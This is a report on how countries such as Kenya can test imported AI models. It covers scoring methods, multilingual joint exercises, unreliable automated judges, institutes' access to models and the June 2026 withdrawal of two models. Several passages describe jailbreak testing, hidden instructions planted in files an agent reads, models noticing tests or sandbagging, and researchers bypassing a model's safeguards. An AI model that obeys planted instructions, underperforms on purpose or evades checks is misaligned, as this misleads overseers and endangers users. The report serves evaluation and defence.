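- The prompts and settings, including how much reasoning the model could do and whether its safeguards were on.
- How the evaluator scored the answers, how many attempts the model had at each item and how the evaluator combined them.
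- The result with a measure of its uncertainty.
- Signs that the model cheated or noticed the test.

The evaluator should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions, and record the exact version of the test code. An average score can hide simple faults. For instance, a model may lose a point for giving the right answer in the wrong format. Someone reading the log would notice this at once.

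The rule about combining attempts can matter more than any other. Suppose the invented chatbot has a 6% chance of failing on each attempt at each message. An evaluator who averages over all attempts would report 6%. An evaluator who gives it five attempts at each message, and counts the message as failed if any attempt fails, would report about 27% (1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27). In practice the second figure would be lower, because failures tend to cluster on difficult messages. The average describes a typical patient's experience, but the second figure is more relevant if one bad answer could kill someone. A legal limit has to specify which figure it applies to.

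A model's results may also depend on which company runs it. Some providers compress the model to save money, for example, or cut the length of text it can handle. A ministry that tests a model through the developer's own service may therefore see better answers than patients get from a local reseller. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

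Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and one of the most common and damaging mistakes is to do this on the same items used for the final score. As a rough guide, the Network suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final test. This split makes results from small test sets much less precise. If the ministry tuned on 300 of its 400 messages, a failure rate of 6% on the remaining 100 would have an interval from about 1.3% to 10.7%. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by testing a finished product exactly as patients receive it, because there is nothing to tune.

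The guidance leaves out several things that an importing country needs: how to build a new test, how to interpret a result, how to test agents, and how to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The Network's members plan to work on agents next.

### Computing, staff and local test items

Free test software still costs money to run because it has to call models. If the ministry sent each of 1,600 messages to the chatbot five times, it would collect 8,000 replies. An automated judge would have to read each reply, bringing the total to 16,000 model calls for one version of one product. Commercial developers charge for calls, and an open-weight model needs suitable computers. Testing agents costs more because a single task can take many steps. The ministry also has to pay for engineers and for Kiswahili-speaking clinicians to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

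The International Network tells evaluators to balance cost against statistical power, but does not say whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice or what an evaluator with little money should do first. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, France's institute suggests that evaluators first establish what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They should then begin with light tests and run more thorough ones only if the light tests reveal something. Under this approach, a ministry that would buy a chatbot whatever the result could skip the test.

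Someone also has to maintain the software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies and testing firms, but only with sustained support from the British government. If Britain stopped paying, the licence would allow other countries to maintain the code themselves, but they would need their own engineers.

Local test items are harder to find than software. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", as quoted in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An IndiaAI official at the same event said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were in place and that more would follow once India had formally set up its AI safety institute. Open Source For You's *AI4Bharat Launches Indic LLM Arena For Indian AI Models*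 describes at least one public means of comparing models for Indian users, a crowd-sourced platform that covers Indian languages and cultural settings. Such comparisons can help a ministry choose between two models, but they do not establish that either is safe enough.

India has this gap despite its universities and software industry, so smaller countries are unlikely to fill theirs quickly. A translated American test item may still include advice to call 911 or a medicine that no Kenyan pharmacy stocks, so local clinicians have to write the items or at least rewrite them. The Trusted AI Commons has no budget for this part of the work.

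### Leaked tests and models that notice them

A country that writes good local test items then has to decide whether to share them. Developers train their models on text from the internet, which can include published tests. A model that has seen the questions may score higher than it would on new ones. Models with internet access can also look up benchmark answers during the test. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off access wherever the task does not need it, but the only sure way to keep a test out of training data is to keep the questions or answers private.

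The more widely the Trusted AI Commons or any other public repository shares a test set, the sooner the set may lose its value. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, partly to keep test data out of training. A repository could similarly publish its software, scoring criteria and some practice items, while each country kept its real questions private and replaced them from time to time.

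Even a private test can leak, because when a ministry sends its questions to a commercial model, the company that runs the model receives them. A contract can forbid the company to store the questions or train on them, but the ministry would struggle to verify that it had complied. Testing an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines avoids this risk.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested, which makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that the prompt may be a test, and the International Network asks evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. But a model may detect a test without any such remark, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. Realistic test items should help. A health ministry with a chatbot already in use could build its test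 from real patient messages, with the patients' consent and their names removed. A foreign laboratory would find these messages hard to imitate. The problem is also probably smaller for tests of knowledge, such as how to recognise a sick child, than for tests of whether a model follows rules when it detects no monitoring.

### The missing pass mark

Even if a ministry pays for the computing, writes its own test items and keeps them secret, it will learn from Inspect only that the chatbot missed 6% of urgent cases. None of the tools provides a standard for judging whether 6% is acceptable. Singapore states that AI Verify does not set ethical standards. Software developers have good reason not to set an acceptable rate, because it depends on what patients would do without the chatbot.

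The ministry can start by comparing the chatbot with people. When the aim is to compare AI with an alternative, the Network recommends measuring human performance on the same items and testing enough people for the result to be statistically sound. If nurses on a telephone line miss 9% of the same messages, a chatbot that misses 6% could save lives, but if the nurses miss only 2%, the chatbot would be worse than the existing service. Where patients have no telephone line, the fair comparison may be with a neighbour's advice. Somebody with public authority has to choose the comparison and write the resulting number into a rule.

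## Joint testing by several countries, and who controls it

Kenya's health ministry could share the work of testing with other governments. One country might supply the computers, another the software, and each would supply people who speak its languages. The International Network has tried this three times, in exercises published in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the lessons about method still apply. The published reports also show which countries did which part of the work.

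### The ten members

The Network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the Network as more like a gathering of separate bodies than a single organisation. They proposed a secretariat, tiers of membership and a joint fund that could help poorer members take part. They also warned that developers might be less willing to open their models to an institute that would share the results with others. The joint exercises largely avoided this problem because the members used mainly public test sets and open-weight models.

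The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator in December 2025, when the members dropped "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Some members also have national aims. The American institute, for example, takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

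### One mathematics test, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The first consists of school mathematics problems, the second tests reading comprehension, and the third tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The reading benchmark includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model will invent an answer. The institutes knew that the first two benchmarks were too easy for current models, but they mainly wanted to find out whether three governments running the same test would get the same result.

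The three teams' mathematics scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives Singapore's original score as 89.9%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to the limit on answer length and the rules the software uses to extract the final number from the text. A correct solution counts as an error if the limit cuts the model off mid-calculation or the software extracts the wrong number. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

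The error rate Singapore measured for the same model fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. If a regulator had required a score of at least 95% for market entry, the model would have failed on Singapore's first result and passed on its second. The British figure, with a margin of 0.6 points either way, would have been too close to the threshold to show whether the model passed.

Scores on the reading test varied more, although no one had made a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where the team had written more detailed instructions and let the model reason before it answered. A legal pass mark therefore means little unless the rule also specifies how the tester may prompt the model. The institutes suggested agreeing on such choices in writing before a test begins.

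Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did much better in English than in Kiswahili or Yoruba, but the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and two models

They brought in native speakers for the second exercise. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, while the United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the language work.

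The test set had 699 English prompts from three public collections. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated them, in whole or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore used its Moonshot software to run the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then graded the same answers.

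On average, people found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English and at most about 10 to 15% below it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. However, both models handled privacy better in some other languages than in English.

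A ministry could not have used these results to choose between the two models. The report names both but labels their results "Model A" and "Model B" without identifying which is which. In Kiswahili, the gap between them reached 31 percentage points in some categories, which would have mattered to a Kenyan buyer.

The native speakers caught problems that a translation program would have missed. Kenya's reviewers found a reply in which a model promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Canada's team, which marked the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. In Japan's tests, one model often replied in English to Japanese prompts.

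Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their verdicts on a second reading. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and Singapore ran each test once, apart from some early consistency checks.

### How an automated judge can reverse a ranking

The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. Most often, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair should be in and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but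 the human reviewers did not.

A judge can have a low overall rate of disagreement with people and still miss many failures. Japan's institute published the details for 400 Japanese answers from each model. For the first model, people found 81 unacceptable answers, and the judge caught 41 of them. It raised no false alarms, so it agreed with people on 90% of the answers even though it missed almost half the failures. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported failure rates of about 10% and 3%, compared with the 20% and 7.5% that people found. The judge may have missed even more failures, because the reviewers could see its verdicts as they worked and may have been influenced by them.

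In that case the judge at least ranked the two models correctly. It could easily rank two languages wrongly if it understands one of them better. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a health chatbot fails on 20% of messages in Kiswahili and 12% in English. The judge catches half the Kiswahili failures and 90% of the English ones, and in both languages it wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. For every 1,000 answers, it would produce these results:

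| | Kiswahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 120 |
| Failures the judge catches | 100 | 108 |
| Good answers the judge wrongly flags | 16 | 18 |
| Failure rate the judge reports | 11.6% | 12.6% |

The chatbot appears slightly safer in Kiswahili, although it actually fails far more often in that language. A larger test would not correct this, because the judge would make the same errors on every new batch of messages.

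The ministry can correct the result if it knows how often the judge errs in each language. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures the judge detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the measured failure rate is *m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranging gives *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For Kiswahili that is (0.116 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 20%.

But only people can establish *s* and *f*, and they have to mark many answers to do so. If clinicians rechecked 100 random Kiswahili answers, they would find about 20 failures, of which the judge would have caught about 10. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's catch rate would run from roughly 28% to 72%. Even if the ministry knew every other figure exactly, the chatbot's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

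Vij and colleagues recommend trying different judges and instructions, and looking for ways to automatically flag borderline answers for people to review. These steps should catch some errors, but not the failures that a judge passes with confidence. A ministry would also need people to check a random sample of accepted answers in each language.

### Agents, tools and worse judges

The Network's third and largest exercise tested AI agents. The United Kingdom again led on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand in full.

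Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as sending the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as sending something to a contact when two contacts had the same name. The tools were simulated. Reviewers and two automated judges read the whole record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use.

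The agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because agents also failed some harmless tasks that they could not complete for technical reasons. Translation added to these failures. For example, if a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find that person. The agents also sometimes identified the setting as artificial. One invented a false identity as requested, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

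The judges did worse than in the second exercise. Depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, and they were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. On Kiswahili tasks about leaking information, each judge disagreed with people about 45% of the time, although Kiswahili had been one of the better languages for the judge in the second exercise. The two exercises used different judges and tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a judge that a ministry has checked on a chatbot may not work on an agent.

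France's institute found one likely source of error. The judges had to work out whether each task was malicious before marking it, although the testers already knew. The institute wrote a version of the instructions without this step and tried it on a model of its own.

In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and European bodies ran two models on public hacking tests and varied the settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no additional successes. However, the agents ran into software faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores, which in a test for dangerous abilities would make a model look safer than it is.

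The Network seems not to have published a joint exercise since. Adan and colleagues looked for one up to October 2026 and found none, and the UK AI Security Institute's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting does not mention a fourth joint test. The members have turned to written guidance instead. In February 2026 they agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, according to the Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Their best-practice document followed in July.

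### Authority over design and authority over infrastructure

Kenya wrote tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues built a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to describe arrangements like this.

They divide power into authority over design and authority over infrastructure. Authority over design belongs to whoever decides what to test and how to score it, and they distinguish setting the rules from contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. Authority over infrastructure belongs to whoever controls the computers, data, funding and access to models. An evaluator holds it if nobody can withdraw these resources at will during the funded period. A charity's grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, but free computing credits from a technology company count only in part.

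The other three terms follow from this division. Access covers the conditions attached to resources, such as how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the models or only sees the output. Adequacy covers technical rigour and fit with the local setting. Independence means the evaluator can choose, publish, repeat and continue its tests without anyone else's approval. Adan and colleagues record credit separately, because a named author may still be unable to run the test again.

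They applied the framework to every member's role in the three exercises, 29 roles in all because the United States did not take part in the third. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the other seven members' roles in it are unknown. The table shows how many exercises each member led, how many it ran models in, and how many it either led or designed something new for.

| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed something new |
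|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. In the third exercise, the European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, which was the reverse of Kenya's position.

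A member can also influence methods without joining a test. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but NIST notes that the February 2026 consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's part in the second and third exercises. Three researchers classified each project independently and then resolved their disagreements.

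African teams were highly independent in only two projects, and in both they controlled the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on advanced processors. A group of South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether software recognises sentiment in five languages. The group had no outside funding, so it used its own computers and paid for cloud services itself. A country can therefore gain this kind of control at modest cost, without its own data centre.

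In three other projects, African researchers designed the benchmark but depended on others for infrastructure. One of them, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. Another, IrokoBench, relied on support from five short-term sources. Adan and colleagues rate all three projects as partially independent. They give the same rating to Lelapa AI, a South African company that designed its own work but trained and tested its model with free credits from Microsoft.

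Two projects were critiques or reviews and ran no models. In the other two, institutions outside Africa did all the design and analysis. A Spanish team, for example, tested software for reading ultrasound scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. It needed only one ordinary graphics card, so lack of hardware cannot explain why the hospitals supplied only images.

Adan and colleagues conclude from these cases that authority over design never produced more than partial independence by itself. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mainly on three benchmarks. It is also partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Independence also depends on the choice of model. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they could train or adapt themselves, while Uhura tested commercial models that only their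 developers could run. Even if Uhura's team had owned a large computing centre, OpenAI could still have cut off the team's access to its models.

### Kenya's growing role, and Canada's

Kenya's part in joint testing has grown. The pilot included results for Kiswahili, but its report mentions no African role in analysing them. In the second exercise, Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on that language. The institute worked from output Singapore produced and used Singapore's marking guide and measures.

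In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they required. Kenya and France were the only members to contribute new tasks without leading a strand. Kenya's team also translated the test set into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity records. The report credits four Kenyan authors.

In the Kiswahili tests, the better agent passed about half the tasks and the weaker one about a fifth. The weaker agent refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information and often switched to English. Even the better agent agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. A health ministry could use that finding to require agents to make both checks before sharing records.

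Kenya was one of four members that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it. The other three, Australia, France and South Korea, all ran tests of their own, but there is no record that Kenya ran a model, and it did not set the scoring. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but the public record shows no computing resources dedicated to it. It also had to rely on judges that were least reliable in its own language. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the judges' errors had the least control over the tools, though they do not claim that the division of work caused those errors.

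National income cannot fully explain why Kenya has no record of running models in any of the three exercises, because Canada, a rich country, has no such record either. Canada translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and Farsi in the third, wrote the analyses and helped with the cybersecurity records. The way the Network divides its work must therefore matter too. The two countries may still have had different reasons, since Kenya may have been unable to run the tests, while Canada may have been able to but preferred to specialise in languages.

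Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published documents, their only source, cannot settle this. The documents do not show whether a country chose its role or had to accept it. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. Official accounts sometimes conflict. Seah and colleagues and the British institute name Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of the third exercise, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they divided the work.

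Central control also has a good technical justification. The pilot showed that three capable teams could get different scores from the same model, and having one operator use one set of software avoids that. The second exercise kept this advantage while letting others check the results. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and then Japan and Australia repeated those in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings on their own systems. Kenya could have done the same for Kiswahili.

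Kenya probably still could, because the members published the test sets, Moonshot is free, and anyone can download the two models. For the second exercise at least, it needs computers and engineers more than permission. It could also look for help outside government, as Australia did when it drew on five research groups, including a university institute and the national science agency's data laboratory, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

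### Conditions for the next joint test

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for joint testing that outsiders could check against the published record, and apply these conditions to Kenya's role in the third exercise.

- Each participant leads on at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring. Kenya met this in part, since it wrote tasks but did not decide how to score them.
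- Each participant gets models and computing directly, rather than only through the leader's platform. Kenya did not.
- The organisers put the terms of access in writing, share them with the participants and grant access for several years. The public record does not show any such terms for Kenya.
- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and the organisers check automated judges in every language. The exercise included Kenya's fraud tasks, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili.
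- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build. Kenya's staff received credit as authors, but there is no documented right to reuse the material or run the tests again.

Checking the judges would bring the quickest benefit, because a country that relies on an unchecked judge may wrongly conclude that models are safer in its own language. The reviewers' marks from the second and third exercises already provide a starting point in each language. Direct access to the models would do more for independence in the long run. This is easy to arrange for open-weight models, but access to a closed model also requires the developer's agreement, which the Network cannot compel.

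## National testing institutes and their access to models

A government that relies on shared software and joint exercises still depends on whoever runs the models. To reach its own judgement, it needs skilled testers and access to a model. Since 2023, about ten governments have set up institutes for this purpose. An institute with enough money can hire staff, but only the developer can give it access to a closed model. Twice in 2026, the American government intervened between American developers and foreigners who wanted to use or test their models.

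### Britain's head start

Bloomberg describes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI is a directorate of the science ministry and started with £100 million from the government. In AISI's account of its early months, its first chair recalled that the ministry employed one AI researcher in June 2023. The team had about two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, when it published its first results on leading models. AISI now has over 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has its own computing resources and "priority access to top models".

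AISI's blog carried about 40 items between February and October 2026, including evaluations of named models, new testing tools and an account of its own worst security failure. Its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from two years of model tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and cannot compel a company to share a model unless Parliament legislates to allow it. In October 2026 the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it instead offers to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards. This voluntary approach probably helps to keep developers cooperative.

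### The smaller institutes

Other countries have mostly placed their institutes inside existing bodies. The table leaves out the American institute and the European Union's AI Office, which work under quite different conditions.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Contribution to testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Led or co-led all three joint exercises; advises on testing whole applications |
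| Japan | A government agency for information technology | Co-led the language exercise and measured how often the automated judge erred |
| South Korea | A state electronics research institute | Ran models in one joint exercise; hosted the International Network in July 2026 |
| Canada | The federal industry department | Translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi; no record of running models |
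| France | Several state bodies working together, without a new legal entity | Wrote new tasks and ran models in one joint exercise |
| Australia | The federal industry department | Ran models in two joint exercises; agreed in May 2026 to share research with AISI |
| Kenya | A permanent government team | Wrote fraud tasks and marked Kiswahili answers; no record of running models |
| India | A network of universities and research institutes | 13 projects under way; not a member of the International Network |

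The institutes' budgets are modest. Canada promised C$50 million over five years when it announced its institute in 2024, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million in late 2025. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average institute at about $10 million and a few dozen staff. It does not break the figure down by country, and because the average includes Britain, it is a poor guide to countries like Kenya. Canada's C$10 million a year, however, is of the same order.

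Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028. Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than 0.5% of this, or at most $21 million, is for oversight and governance. A middle-income country could therefore fund an average institute by redirecting a very small part of its planned AI spending.

India has the money and the researchers but has been slow to create an AI safety institute. The government chose to spread the work across universities instead of building one central laboratory. This makes use of existing staff, but a network of research projects has no obvious person to sign an agreement with a developer, guard a confidential model or answer a minister's question within a week. On 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, with a picture caption warning that if India waited, others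 would define AI safety for the developing world. Six days later, with the institute still not formally set up, an IndiaAI official said that India should take part in the talks on AI safety between the United States and China, according to Business Standard. India would have a stronger claim to join them if it had its own test results to contribute.

### The charge that institutes test the wrong systems

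Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that even a well-funded institute of the present kind would miss most of the harm. In their view, these institutes study what the most advanced models might do, such as help make biological weapons, hack networks or escape human control, while nobody checks the software that already decides who gets a benefit or a hospital bed. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published independent checks of systems in use and found fewer than twenty from the past ten years in all of Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia.

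The few existing audits suggest how much can go wrong when a system is unchecked. One Latin American government used software to score 3.9 million children for their risk of abuse or neglect, based on 280 variables. Auditors found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it has not been released. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered an examination of a facial recognition system that police could legally use only to find fugitives. Officials turned out to have run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

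Auditors can also have trouble getting access to systems that don't involve a frontier lab. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match welfare records, but it could not get access and published its method instead. Governments that complain about closed American models may be just as unwilling to give outsiders access to their own systems.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate part of their case when they write that the institutes' mandates include no monitoring after deployment. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement of its plans, covers risks from AI systems "before and after they are deployed". The institute has since studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how people use about 177,000 tools built for AI agents, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask in five languages. Singapore's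 institute advises on testing finished applications. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, also carried out several of the audits they count, which gives them an interest in the conclusion.

Judging by their published reasoning, the institutes believe they have to choose which models to test. Britain's institute, AISI, has acknowledged that it cannot test every model. It explained in October 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the state of the art, because it expected them to teach it most about where AI was heading. It added that a state body can use information about national security that private auditors do not have. This division of labour is sensible for Britain because it also has courts, sectoral regulators and hundreds of private firms that check AI.

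A country without those other checks should hesitate before copying AISI's approach. None of AISI's studies is an audit of a particular child-welfare system. If Kenya can afford only one team, testing the health chatbot its clinics already use should take priority over studying whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network, which richer institutes are already doing. Both kinds of work can use the same engineers and much of the same software.

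### A proposal for an African institute

Small countries could also share an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for all of Africa as part of a five-point plan, along with an early-warning system with test sets in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum on AI safety under the African Union. The paper found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states it had data on.

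They also wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although Kenya had joined the International Network in 2024. The Network's members are government bodies of various kinds, so a country can belong without having a dedicated institute.

The African proposal partly answers Galdon Clavell and Magaard, because its agenda starts from harms that Africans have already experienced. Segun and colleagues mention altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray. A shared institute could spread the cost of language specialists and computers over many countries. It would also have more bargaining power than any single member when asking a developer for access. An essay from Brookings, an American research organisation, suggests that African governments negotiate for access to models when they sign wider AI agreements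 with leading countries.

But a continental institute would have to decide which countries' languages and products to test first, and it could not order a hospital in Nairobi to stop using a chatbot. Each country would still need its own authority that could read the institute's findings and act on them.

### What each kind of access reveals

An institute's access to a model limits what it can find, however good its staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. Five access arrangements are common enough to compare.

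| Access | What a tester can find | What stays hidden | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users, in any language | Abilities that filters block; changes the developer makes without notice | The developer |
| Early access, before release | Faults the developer can still repair | Changes made between the test and the release | The developer, or its government |
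| Filters switched off | The most the model can do for a determined user | Whether the filters work | The developer, or its government |
| Internals | Signs that a model conceals an ability or recognises a test | Anything the developer leaves out of its records | The developer, or its government |
| Downloaded weights | All of the above for that model, including how easily someone can remove its safeguards | The developer's records; anything about closed models | Nobody, once the tester has a copy |

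The Kenyan health ministry can send its Kiswahili messages through the public interface and count the urgent cases the chatbot misses. Ordinary access is the best kind for this test because the ministry wants to know what patients will experience. It is much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to write an attack on a computer network, the tester learns that it refused on that occasion, but not whether it could have written the attack. Someone who later finds a way round the refusal would get an answer the tester never saw.

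For that reason, AISI asks developers to turn off the filters that block hacking. If the model still cannot do the task, testers have better grounds for concluding that it lacks the ability, unless it is performing below its ability, as models sometimes do. This behaviour is known as sandbagging. Testers who can read the numerical activity inside the model while it works may be able to detect signs of sandbagging that its answers do not show. In December 2025 AISI published a contest that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

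Early access gives a developer time to repair a fault and defenders time to prepare. Its value to an importing country depends on what the country can do with that time. The British institute can tell the national cyber security agency which kinds of attack to expect. A ministry that learned three weeks early of a model's weakness in Kiswahili could warn its clinics or postpone an order, but it could not delay the release.

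*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers want to protect their models while evaluators need to protect their test questions, and that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. The paper explores cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to protect both sides. In one such arrangement, the model would be tested on the questions inside a sealed part of a processor that neither the developer nor the evaluator could read.

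### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order letting federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary. Within two weeks, the government showed that it also had compulsory powers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down immediately for all users, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The company said Amazon researchers had prompted the order by reporting that they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software flaws that an attacker might exploit.

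The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI announced the same day that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration had approved, and added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 30 June Fable 5 became available to everyone again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US-based organisations.

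Few foreign customers are likely to have depended on models that were only days old, but the same order could have applied to a model that a clinic had used for a year. A country that imports AI can test a model thoroughly, find it safe and still lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to the test. Officials who approve a system for an essential service should therefore ask what happens if it becomes unavailable.

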